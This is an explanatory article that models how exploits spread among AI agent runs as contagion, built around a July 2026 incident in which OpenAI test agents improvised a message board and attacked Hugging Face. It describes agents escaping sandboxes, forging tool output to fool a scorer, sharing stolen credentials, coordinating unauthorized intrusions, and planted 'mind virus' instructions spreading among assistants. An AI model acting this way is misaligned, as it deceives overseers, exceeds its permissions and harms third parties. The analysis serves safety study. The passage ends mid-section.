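# Modeling the Spread of Exploits Among AI Agents as Contagion

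## Agents, exploits and the idea of contagion

Contagion models describe how something passes from one member of a population to the next. Physicians and mathematicians built the early ones for infectious disease, and sociologists later adapted them to rumors, strikes and new technologies. Researchers now apply them to AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. When many agents work at the same time and can reach a shared location, a trick that one of them finds can spread to hundreds of others. This happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing swapped methods on an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It is still an open question whether a single contact is enough to pass on a trick, as with a cold, or whether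 most agents adopt it only after enough others have, as with workers joining a strike.

### What a run is, and what runs share

The unit to count is the *agent run*, which is one execution of an AI model on one task, from launch to exit, with its own tools and its own context (the text the model has in view). Two runs of the same model count as two members of the population, as two patients would. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses the same unit and draws on about 1,300 transcripts, each holding the actions and reasoning of a single run. METR evaluates AI models, and OpenAI let two METR staff members and a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research study the July records on OpenAI's premises.

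Labs launch thousands of runs because a single run is weak evidence of what a model can do. ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test in use during the July incident, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI tried them many times with different models and limits on reasoning. According to METR, that week's experiments included tens of thousands of runs in parallel, some with budgets large enough to last for days. Training adds more runs, because in reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward.

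The designers meant these runs to be isolated from one another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate container for each run, a computing environment with its own files and programs. But a run that writes software has to install packages, the ready-made libraries on which most code depends, and letting every container download them from the internet would have weakened that isolation. OpenAI therefore kept an internal package server, a product called Artifactory, and until early July it gave many workloads the same credential to access it. Some workloads could also read internet pages through a shared web cache.

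The setup that kept runs off the internet also gave them a shared space, the package server. METR found that the server did not separate its users' activity, and runs noticed traces of one another there before any of them tried to send a message.

A *shared channel* is any place that one run can write to and another can read, whether or not anyone meant it for messages. Stored memory can serve as one. OpenAI found cases in training where runs wrote notes into shared infrastructure as a kind of external memory, and other runs that came across the notes inferred that they were not the only ones running. The channel can also be outside the lab's systems. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported, in which instances of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 coordinated across evaluation runs through public code repositories.

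### Exploit, exposure, adoption

An *exploit* is a reusable way to get access or a score that the task's designers did not intend. Security engineers use the word more narrowly, for a technique that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Both senses apply in ExploitGym, where the assignment is to attack a given program through a given flaw. Using that flaw is intended, so a run has used an exploit in the wider sense when it gets the answer some other way. OpenAI gives a simpler example from training, in which a run had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The run found a way into where the original was stored, copied it, and earned a reward. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

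How reusable an exploit is affects how many runs are susceptible to it. The answer to one question helps only the runs that have that question. A much larger part of the population is susceptible to a working credential for a server that every run can reach, because it helps all of them.

*Exposure* occurs when a run reads about an exploit or sees another run use it. *Adoption* is a run's first use of the exploit, or its first act in a joint activity. Where adoption begins depends on the *case definition*, the rule investigators use to decide what counts as a case, and changing the rule can change the count a good deal. For each run in the July incident, METR charted when it first encountered the message board, when it first wrote there, and when it first took part in the attack. Counting adoption from the first encounter would classify every run that read the board as an attacker.

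### From patients to agent runs

Epidemic models sort a population into compartments and track how people move between them. Brauer (2017), in *Mathematical epidemiology*, describes the usual three. Susceptible people have not caught the disease, infected people can pass it on, and removed people have had it and can neither catch nor spread it again. Some models add an exposed compartment. It is easy to define the same compartments for agents.

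| Epidemic state | State of an agent run |
|---|---|
| Susceptible | Unexposed: still working, and has not met the exploit |
| Exposed | Has read about the exploit or seen another run use it, but has not used it |
| Infected | Adopter: has used the exploit at least once |
| Removed | Exited or stopped |

It is also easy to take the contagion analogy too literally. In disease models, "exposed" individuals have already caught the infection and will become infectious after a delay, but an "exposed" agent run may read about an exploit and never use it.

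The comparison with contagion is loose largely because an exploit is information. A run that adopts an exploit but leaves no trace on any channel cannot pass it on, while one that never used a method can still post it and lead a hundred others to adopt it. A run's notes can also spread an exploit after the run has exited, whereas *Sensitivity to model structure*, a comparison of epidemic models, describes removed individuals as playing no further part in the epidemic. A store from which new runs can pick up an exploit after its author has exited is a *reservoir*, the epidemiologists' term for the animals or places in which a disease persists between outbreaks.

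Unlike a person catching a cold, a run can also weigh an exploit and decide whether to use it. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measure how language-model agents adopt claims instead of assuming a rule, because such agents can interpret a claim and reason about its source before accepting it. METR's transcripts contain similar reasoning about the July attack, including from some runs that recognized it as out of scope and joined anyway. Investigators therefore cannot tell which runs acted on a message just from knowing which ones read it.

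The basic epidemic model assumes a fixed population that mixes evenly, with nobody arriving or leaving and permanent immunity after recovery. A lab's population of runs violates nearly all of these assumptions. Runs arrive in batches, and they end when their budget is spent or when something stops them. METR found that a large share of the runs on the message board ended together in the early hours of July 12, probably because some outside process killed them. A fall in new adoptions after such a shutdown is not evidence that the exploit had stopped spreading on its own.

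A run that passes over an exploit isn't necessarily immune to it either, since it can return an hour later, after its own attempts have failed. OpenAI found that runs with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. But these runs also had more time to come across it, so the figure doesn't show whether their reluctance weakened or they found the board later.

### Simple and complex contagion

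In a *simple contagion*, each exposure has its own independent chance of causing adoption, so a single exposure can be enough. For example, someone who has caught a cold from a child doesn't need to catch it from a spouse as well (Centola and Macy, 2007, *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*). In a *complex contagion*, adoption depends on reinforcement, usually from several distinct sources. For example, almost everyone stays in a dull lecture after one person leaves, but leaving becomes easy once half a row has gone.

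Complex contagion requires exposure to several sources, while simple contagion can occur through a single source, even if it takes many exposures. A weakly infectious germ may take twenty encounters to infect someone, but this is still simple contagion because any one of them could have caused the infection and all twenty can be with the same person. For agents, the comparison is between a run that reads one author's note twenty times and a run that reads notes from several authors. Studies of people cannot show whether several copies of one model count as distinct sources to another copy of that model.

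The theory of simple contagion grew out of medicine. In 1906 W.H. Hamer proposed that the rate of new infections depends on how many people are susceptible and how many are infective. Ronald Ross, who had shown how malaria passes between mosquitoes and humans, used a similar model to dispute the common belief that malaria would last as long as there were mosquitoes. He argued that reducing their numbers below a critical level would be enough to end the disease, and field trials confirmed this. Kermack and McKendrick published the general epidemic model in 1927. This work gave rise to the *reproduction number*, the average number of further cases that one case causes in a population not yet exposed to the disease. If it is below one, the outbreak dies out.

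Sociologists started from differences between people. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the share of a group that must act before that person will. Suppose a hundred people are in a square, one with a threshold of 0%, one with a threshold of 1%, and so on up to 99%. The person at 0% breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1%, and the two of them bring in the person at 2%, until all hundred are rioting. If the person at 1% had a threshold of 2% instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join in.

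Newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first square and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds differ by a single person. Granovetter's warning was against reading individual dispositions off a collective outcome, and it carries over to agents rather well. Two almost identical batches of runs could produce a mass incident and a single cheat, and neither result would by itself measure how inclined the model is to cheat. (Granovetter, as it happens, thought "contagion" the wrong word for all this, since people respond to more than the last person they saw.)

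Centola and Macy brought the two traditions together. Granovetter had argued in 1973 that acquaintances carry news farther than close friends do, because acquaintances link groups that otherwise have little contact. Centola and Macy accepted this for disease and information but not for behavior that is costly, risky or controversial, because such behavior needs more than one source to spread and a single long link supplies only one. Their result has held up with qualifications. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reverses it for models with some noise, in which people sometimes adopt before reaching their threshold.

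Some things are hard to classify as a simple or complex contagion. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) lists gossip with disease as a simple contagion, but Centola and Macy had already pointed out that people may not believe gossip until independent sources confirm it. Exploits seem just as mixed. An agent needs to read a working password only once and test it once. Joining a campaign that might make a run fail its own task is more like joining a strike, which people may not do until they see others join. When an incident involves both kinds of contagion, it is sensible to model them separately.

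### The same exploit without any contact

Both kinds of model assume that adopters got the idea from someone else. Centola and Macy say explicitly that independent invention is not usually what makes strikes, fads and urban legends widespread. This assumption is reasonable for people but less so for copies of one AI model. The copies share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, and they often have similar tasks and the same tools, so many of them can independently find the same way around an obstacle.

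*Independent discovery* is adoption by a run that worked out the exploit itself, without exposure to another run. OpenAI reports that on July 9 one run gained full control of the machine underneath its sandbox (the sealed test environment), and a second run independently gained the same access later that night. The message board was also invented more than once. METR found that the run that founded the main board did not know that others had begun a different one about five hours earlier.

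The tasks themselves encouraged exploits, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and an agent given an impossible task has good reason to look for another way to score. Anderson makes a related distinction between misbehavior that spreads from agent to agent and misbehavior that some feature of a shared environment triggers in many agents at once. If a hundred agents adopt an exploit in one afternoon, it may therefore have spread between them, or a hundred copies of the same model may have each found it when they met the same obstacle.

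### Why the choice of model matters

These accounts lead to different forecasts of how fast an exploit spreads and how to stop it. Under simple contagion, where one exposure can be enough, a single post on a channel that everyone reads may reach a whole batch of runs at once, and every exposure that staff prevent removes a chance of adoption. Under complex contagion, where runs need to see several others adopt the exploit first, growth may be slow and then abrupt, and keeping the number of visible adopters low can work even when some messages get through. Splitting a population into small groups should help more against simple contagion, because members of a small group can still reinforce one another. *Fragmented social networks promote complex behavioural contagions over infectious disease spread* (Wijayatilake, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) reports that pattern in simulations on 580 animal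 networks, although the difference was smaller than theory had predicted. Delay may do more harm under complex contagion. In simulations by Banerjee and Moghaddas, a belief that had taken over a population of thirty agents persisted after the experimenters withdrew all the pressure that had established it, though the beliefs were about tomorrow's weather and commute times, which have little in common with stolen credentials. If runs are finding the exploit separately, closing the channel will not stop them, and someone has to repair the flaw or withdraw the tasks that lead runs to look for it.

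## The OpenAI agents that shared exploits in 2026

OpenAI calls the July 2026 incident the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorization. It is also a rare chance to study how exploits spread, because most of the messages between runs survived, along with transcripts of the runs writing and reading them. Exploits began spreading two months before the attack. By the time the runs reached Hugging Face, they had built one message board, lost it, and started another.

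### Two models and a test with impossible tasks

METR estimates that about 95% of the runs in the attack used OpenAI's unreleased internal research model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI trained the internal research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and says it is similar in scale to Sol. OpenAI ran both models without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products because it wanted to measure their full ability.

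Almost all of these runs had ExploitGym tasks, in which a run must bring back a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it broke into its target program. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs, by mistake, cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI counted 198 unsolved tasks out of 898, or 22%. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, about 270 should have stayed unsolved, so either the creators' estimate is too high or models earned credit for some impossible tasks by another route. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that runs discussed on the message board were among the 198 unsolved ones.

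Within hours of opening the main board, the runs had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They could have simply submitted those flags, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how a run had obtained its flag. But according to the task instructions, other approaches would fail, and the runs had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would examine their transcripts. They called a run "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they expected the scorer to find the flag in the transcript and disqualify the run.

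Most of the board's projects followed from this mistake. Runs tried to swap their targets for easier ones, forge the record of their actions, and tamper with the grading. METR found forged tool results in at least 96 transcripts, all of them small tests. It concluded that the Hugging Face attack grew out of the same effort, because runs hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. The mistaken belief also gave runs with very different tasks the same problem, so a single method of fooling the scorer would have been useful to hundreds of them.

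### The first message board

On May 12, a run in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another run might have the file, so it left a note on the Artifactory package server asking for a copy. The next day, other runs that were probing the server began to find notes like this and added their own. Their shared credential also let them write files, so they did not have to break in.

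By May 26, runs had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access at around the same time, eight weeks before OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

On June 26, runs working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server. Over the next eight days, they used that access to run their own commands, and they shared credentials and results on the board. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. OpenAI reports that responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that it was using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

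Late on July 4, the runs used the server that hosted the board so heavily that it became unavailable, and the engineers who came to restore it found unauthorized accounts and software. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5 and switched to a fresh one on July 6, which erased every message. It also withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the route that runs had used to become administrators. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the board existed or how much the messages between runs mattered.

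Despite the erasure, the population in the July outbreak was not entirely new to the idea of messaging other runs. The internal research model had trained while the first board was open, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced improvised messaging in rare cases. Some runs may therefore have been inclined to look for others before they read any messages.

### The second board and the attack

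OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7, and the earliest run in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC. By just after midnight, agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt server. Later on July 8, agents discovered that they could create folders on the server and use the folder names as messages, which required only the permissions needed to install packages. The agent that started the main message board had an impossible task and posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, agents in more than 50 runs were posting there.

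On July 9, the runs broke into a computing environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider, and gained easier access to the internet. The board's founder handed its notes to a newer run with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer run then divided the work of deceiving the scorer among hundreds of other runs.

At about 09:40 on July 10, a run found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. The credentials did not lead to a mass attack that day. Runs requested access to private datasets and tried to open accounts, and Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots.

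Early on July 11, the run that had found the credentials also found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose its own files. The server disclosed the first secrets at 04:38, and live credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems were on the board by 05:04. After another run reproduced and posted the method, hundreds of runs left other projects to join in. At 16:07, a run executed a command on one of Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, the runs went from controlling a single server process to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. By the end, runs had executed commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

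The mass shutdown early on July 12 removed all eleven runs that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Hugging Face locked out the remaining runs on July 13. The same day, runs resumed attacking OpenAI's package server and regained administrator access.

### Detection

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attackers had reached its data.

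On July 19, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual account activity around the package server. Runs of a third model, also unreleased, had found a stolen signing key and working code that earlier runs had left in the server's cache, and had used them to make themselves administrators. The cache had acted as a reservoir through which an exploit passed from one model to another. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that afternoon.

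On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the runs had stored with an outside provider. According to the software developer Simon Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face for help revoking the credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that the two companies were looking at the same incident. Hugging Face had also come across the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

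### How many runs took part

| Group | Number | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Runs launched in the July experiments | Tens of thousands | Exact figure withheld |
| Runs that took part in the main board, July 8–13 | About 1,200 | 6% of launches if there were 20,000; 2% if there were 60,000 |
| Runs that took part in the attack | About 700 | 58% of the runs on the board |
| Messages and files on the board | Over 70,000 | Nearly 60 per run on the board |

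OpenAI withheld the number of launches as commercially sensitive, so it is impossible to calculate how likely a run was to find the board. The transcripts can't be used to estimate this either, because METR received nearly all of them through a search for runs that had interacted with the board. That left no comparison group of runs that worked on the same tasks without finding it.

The message count consists of roughly 63,000 ordinary messages and 6,000 files, which the runs had cut into about a million fragments because a folder name can hold so little. Some of the files were complete, documented tools that another run could use immediately, while a message might be only an offer of help. Counting every item as one exposure would ignore this difference.

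The two models may have differed in how readily they joined the attack. Sol produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts (about 10%) in the set that OpenAI assembled by searching for board activity, but made up only about 5% of the attackers. Sol may have been more reluctant, or its runs may have had smaller budgets or started at different times, and the published figures do not separate these explanations.

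### Who investigated, and on what terms

Hugging Face, the victim, published the first public account. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". On July 27, Hugging Face published a long technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which Willison (2026) recommended as a crash course in modern security in a post with the same title. At that point OpenAI had not yet explained how its agents got out of their sandbox. It gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference in August and published its technical report on August 26, the same day METR published its own.

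Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on July 11, the day message board traffic peaked. Yet the timeline describes a single intruder. A passage quoted in *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* refers to "an autonomous AI agent" that spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds of runs that share credentials and continue one another's work can easily look like one persistent attacker from the outside. The figure of 700 comes from OpenAI's internal records.

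OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and virtually all the transcripts it saw date from July 7 or later. That period excluded the first notes in May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. METR's remit also did not cover how training had produced the behavior or whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere.

The three investigators had six days on the premises over three visits. The selection of transcripts they started with covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack, and OpenAI then supplied a far more complete set. They had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught it making errors and taking a charitable view of other agents' deception, and could not rule out that it had lied. The investigators could not run experiments on the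 internal research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the runs' reasoning to thirty, and METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

Critics objected that an investigation should not be called independent when its subject chooses the dates and questions, can cut the text, and decides whether to invite the investigators back. METR had partly conceded the point in a footnote, writing that it knew a harsh report could discourage AI companies from letting outsiders in, and that this had affected its judgment during drafting and redaction. It still stood by its substantive conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis.

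The footnote is candid, but it does not resolve the objection, which is more about OpenAI's power over the process than about METR's honesty. For anyone studying how the exploits spread, the missing launch figures and weeks probably matter more than any softened wording.

### Where the accounts differ

METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, but OpenAI drew on METR's work when writing it. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigations would be, and their disagreements deserve attention.

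OpenAI and METR disagree about when the second board began. OpenAI dates the first message to 16:01 on July 8, but METR says the main board was founded at about 23:00. They may differ partly because they counted different things. METR found that the founder had been creating test folders for seven hours before it wrote anything meant for another run, so its first folder would date from about 16:00. An earlier board, in a different part of the server, was also active by 17:00.

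OpenAI reports that the run found 14 Hugging Face credentials on July 10, all valid, while METR mentions two working ones. Willison's summary says OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 16, but the technical report says July 17. Neither difference changes the order of events.

OpenAI says the runs were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks most were looking for information about the scorer. A stolen solution would have helped only runs with the same task, so if METR is right, far more runs had a reason to join the attack.

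## How an exploit passes from one agent to another

In July, hundreds of runs had a reason to use what others had found. But an exploit spreads only if one run discovers the method and writes it down, and another run comes across the note, gets the method to work and passes it on.

### The steps of one transmission

A run can harm itself while looking for exploits, because runs often experiment on the systems that keep them going. On July 9, a run reported that its container had crashed and restarted, and other runs wanted to know how to cause this on purpose. One volunteer tried and never reported back. Its method did not spread, but METR found that over the next ten minutes other runs posted warnings that the damage was permanent and that nobody should repeat the test.

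An agent that finds a working exploit still has to write the method down for others, which may happen minutes or weeks later. Runs had reached the internet through the package server by May 26, partly with help from the board, but OpenAI dates the first evidence of runs explicitly sharing the commands to June 26. On July 11, live Hugging Face credentials were on the board 26 minutes after a run extracted the first secrets. Runs occasionally held back from sharing. One considered keeping a method to itself until it had found what it wanted, because heavy use might lead someone to fix the flaw.

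The note then has to get through the channel intact. METR identified 5,855 files, each split across hundreds or thousands of folder names, and could decode 4,489 of the files. The other 1,366 (23%) appeared to be incomplete or corrupted. Runs that had the author's method for dividing files may have been able to read some of these, but a program with a missing piece usually won't work.

Agents may miss a message even on a channel they can all read. The part of the server holding the main board had about 20 million entries by July 19, and only about 1.2 million of them were messages or pieces of files. Runs began their message names with "zz". METR believes they did this because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages first. By the evening of July 9, the top-level list was 14 megabytes long, and one run gave its size as a reason to start a separate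 folder for replies.

A run that reads about an exploit may have no use for it. One run asked another for an exploit it had mentioned, then learned that the exploit worked on a different program. Other runs refused on principle. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that saw others taking over Hugging Face's servers and reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." Such refusals were rare. METR estimates that over 90% of the 533 runs that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon took part in it.

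Some runs hesitated and then went ahead. OpenAI describes one that was going to execute code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because its task did not cover them. Another run posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first run treated this as authorization, although the message contained no new method.

Passing an exploit on matters less on a message board than passing a disease on does in a chain of patients, because new readers can still see the original post. But later posts can make the exploit more convincing. For example, after one run suggested the method for computing flags, another extracted the real flag from its own target and confirmed that it matched the computed one.

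### Routes between runs

A direct message lets the sender choose a run that needs the information. When the founder of the July board passed its notes to a newer run with the same task, the newer run saw that its predecessor had already inspected some of the source code, so it skipped that work. Anyone could read direct messages on that board, but about 25,000 of its roughly 63,000 messages were replies that named a sender or a recipient, and METR suspects that its search missed many others.

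The founder also passed on the mistaken belief about the scorer, and the newer run organized much of its work around that belief. METR sampled 30 transcripts at random and found that 9 of the runs had received assignments from the newer run, directly or through others.

Shared files have no particular recipient, and a reader may learn from them just by looking, as happened with mailboxes on the board. On the evening of July 9, a run created a folder where others could leave it messages and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second run created a mailbox, apparently without knowing of the first, and a message arrived after another five hours. A third mailbox appeared a few hours after that. Within about seven minutes another run had inspected it and copied the pattern, which is the earliest clear case of copying that METR found. By July 13, runs had sent around 19,500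 messages through mailboxes. They didn't need written instructions because they could see how a mailbox worked from its name and contents.

Files can even carry information from a run to itself after a reset. Container resets returned a run's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. METR found a run that came across messages it did not remember sending.

A reservoir can also pass an exploit to runs that start later. In the most serious case, runs of a third model found a stolen signing key on July 19. OpenAI explains that this model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior, so the exploit did not depend on the author and the reader being copies of one model. The key also let the runs create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so they did not have to keep a hidden program running on the server.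 METR also saw signs that a less harmful practice had been passed on. On July 13, runs began to sign messages cryptographically to prove who had written them, and a later wave of runs that rediscovered the board adopted the practice.

### Inheritance through training

An exploit, or at least the habit of looking for one, can also reach a run through the model's weights. If a run finds an answer in another run's note and scores well, reinforcement learning makes the model a little more likely to look for notes. Every later run of that model starts with the changed weights, even if it never receives a message. Biologists make a similar distinction between horizontal transmission, from one individual to another, and vertical transmission, from parent to offspring.

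The internal research model had the opportunity for this because OpenAI trained it in May and June, while the first board was open. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning produced during one of the training runs behind the model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply, as did out-of-bounds probing of the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of teaching models to work in teams. The models had learned to exchange information through an official tool, and in rare cases they improvised a channel when the tool was not available.

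OpenAI illustrates this with a hypothetical note, encoded in a web address, in which one agent gives the answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19. The reader gains an answer, and the writer gains one if the reader replies, so both could score higher.

The model probably inherited a tendency rather than a ready-made plan for a message board. The second board used folder names instead of files, and its founder thought of contacting other runs only after spending seven hours creating test folders. A run that already had a plan would presumably have been faster.

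Commentators have given training a larger role. On August 8, Willison (2026) suspected that the trouble having started during training was key to understanding what went wrong. In *What Happened*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) goes further and says that models in training built a board to share ways of hacking and cheating, and that OpenAI trained them on that basis. OpenAI itself claims that reinforcement of improvised channels "likely" made the idea of a message board more obvious to the July runs.

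The evidence supports OpenAI's cautious wording better than a stronger claim. The communication became more serious as training went on, but a more capable model might also have become better at improvising channels for other reasons. A direct test would give the same tasks and an empty server to versions of the model from before and after the first board, and compare how often each tried to leave messages. The test matters for counting cases because an inherited tendency leaves no record of exposure in the transcript, so a hundred runs that inherited the habit of looking for messages would appear to have discovered it independently.

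The tendency could also pass to other models, since developers often train one model on another's output. METR's remit did not cover whether OpenAI had trained production models on the internal research model's output. On July 25, OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and its derivatives.

### Why one technique spread and earlier ones did not

The runs' attempts to forge tool output provide the best evidence on what makes an exploit easy to pass on. A run's transcript records the result of each command, and the runs wanted to control what their imagined scorer would read there. On the morning of July 9, the newer run that had received the founder's notes began assigning others to work on forging output. At 12:43 it posted evidence that it had broken out of its container, along with code to help others do the same, but it had not yet forged any output.

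METR found at least three runs that seem to have forged output before anyone posted a widely used method. One run's transcript ends about 22 seconds after it succeeded, probably because it had crashed its container or the service that handled its commands. The other two do not seem to have posted easy-to-use code with documentation, and few others used their methods.

Late that afternoon, a run called GSTX[big] announced that it could insert forged text ahead of a command's real output, and posted reusable source code. Another run immediately asked whether this could fake the capture of a flag. GSTX[big] said yes, but recommended testing with harmless text first, because a failed attempt might expose the run to its flag and "poison" it. Several runs reproduced the result and reported back. One extended the method to also fake the code that shows whether a command succeeded. By the end of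 the day, at least 30 runs had forged output in their transcripts.

The bundle saved its readers most of the work, because they did not have to invent the method or fully understand it, and they could tell from a single harmless test whether it worked. The bundle may also have made the attempt safer. That evening, seven runs stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. Another run then warned volunteers to stop an experiment that injected too much output, although METR did not confirm that the experiment caused the exits.

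Later versions spread in the same form. Early on July 11, a run found a way to hide a command's real output completely. A few hours later, another run posted an even more powerful version in 21 parts, with notes on how a run could avoid disabling itself. A reader reassembled the parts and got them to work. METR found forged output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied. The true number is probably higher, since METR's search missed some cases, including one by the board's founder.

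METR also ranked messages by how much they changed what their readers did. The GSTX[big] bundle came 43rd. Another bundle of code, part of the plan to swap difficult targets for easier ones, came first. The ranks are approximate because an AI model supplied the scores.

Packaging could plausibly explain the difference, but METR says it is not sure why the earlier methods failed to spread. It reconstructed the times of individual actions and warns that errors in those times could have put the runs in the wrong order, so the three "earlier" discoveries may not have been earlier. GSTX[big] also had the advantage that readers were waiting for a solution, because a coordinator had spent hours directing runs to the problem.

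The totals of 30 and 96 also include every run that forged output, whatever its method. For example, another run developed its own alternative within half an hour of the 21-part bundle. The totals are therefore an upper limit on how many detected cases came from copying, and the number of runs that used the GSTX[big] bundle itself is unknown.

### What controlled experiments measured

Researchers had studied self-copying text well before the July incident. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traces the work back to 2024, when Lee and Tiwari showed that planted instructions could spread through messages between language models. Another early attack used email assistants that automatically stored incoming mail and retrieved it when they wrote new messages. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that with this kind of storage the software copies the text, so it can spread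 without persuading an agent to pass it on.

Their own experiments tested persuasion. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes agents who adopt it behave in ways that spread it. In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent started with an ideology and the task of spreading it, and could only send messages. At the end, a language model graded each agent's memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which meant clear advocacy of the ideology, counted as adoption.

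Whether an idea spread depended heavily on its content. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Concern for the welfare of AI systems spread in all of these models except DeepSeek V3.2, which did not write to its memory file in that test. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of ability, so DeepSeek V3.2 may have adopted the idea without recording it.

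Adoption fell when the first agent could reach only one teammate, who then had to pass the idea to the rest. The idea usually stopped with that teammate. But the researchers had refined their text in a network where the first agent could message everyone, so its spread had not depended on a teammate passing it on. In another setting, agents met in a chain, exchanged a few messages and lost their context between meetings. Ideas could still spread because agents copied them into memory and configuration files, along with an instruction to pass them on.

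*Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a personal AI assistant that had a private memory. The assistants never messaged each other directly. They only read, wrote and edited documents that their users exchanged, and one document contained a planted goal with instructions for carrying it forward. The researchers ran 36 such groups twice for each of four models and counted an assistant as having adopted the goal if its memory preserved it. They also ran each model in three larger groups of 30 assistants, with three planted documents per group.

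| Model | Adopted the goal after reading a document that carried it | Assistants reached in small groups | Trials in which the chain reached a fourth assistant | Assistants reached in groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

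Most assistants that read a document carrying the goal adopted it. The main obstacle to its spread was that, depending on the model, only 18% to 55% of the documents unaffected assistants read carried the goal. If the lowest rates of exposure (18%) and adoption (69%) belong to the same model, an unaffected assistant running that model had, on average, about a 12% chance of adopting the goal each time it read a document.

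Such documents were scarce because assistants often failed at the last step, passing the goal on. Assistants that had adopted the goal reproduced it in 69% of the new documents they wrote, but about half as often with GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6.

In the groups of 30, the number of adopters grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. Epidemics usually accelerate at first because each new case can infect others. Here, a fixed task schedule determined who read which document and when, so new adopters could not speed up the reading. The July message board had no such limit, since any run could list all the messages at any time.

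Documents also acted as reservoirs. In one trial, a document from the fifth time step kept affecting new readers for another 41 steps. It reached 14 assistants directly and accounted for 22 of the trial's 30 adoptions. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended an outbreak like this, because the assistant could read the same document again.

The high rates depend partly on a service that the attacker controlled. In the main experiments, assistants sent their new documents through this service, which restored a clean copy of the planted text. Without it, the text degraded as assistants summarized and reworded it. The researchers also tuned the text separately for each model, with very different amounts of effort, so the table is not a reliable ranking of how susceptible the models are.

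### Contagious text and useful exploits

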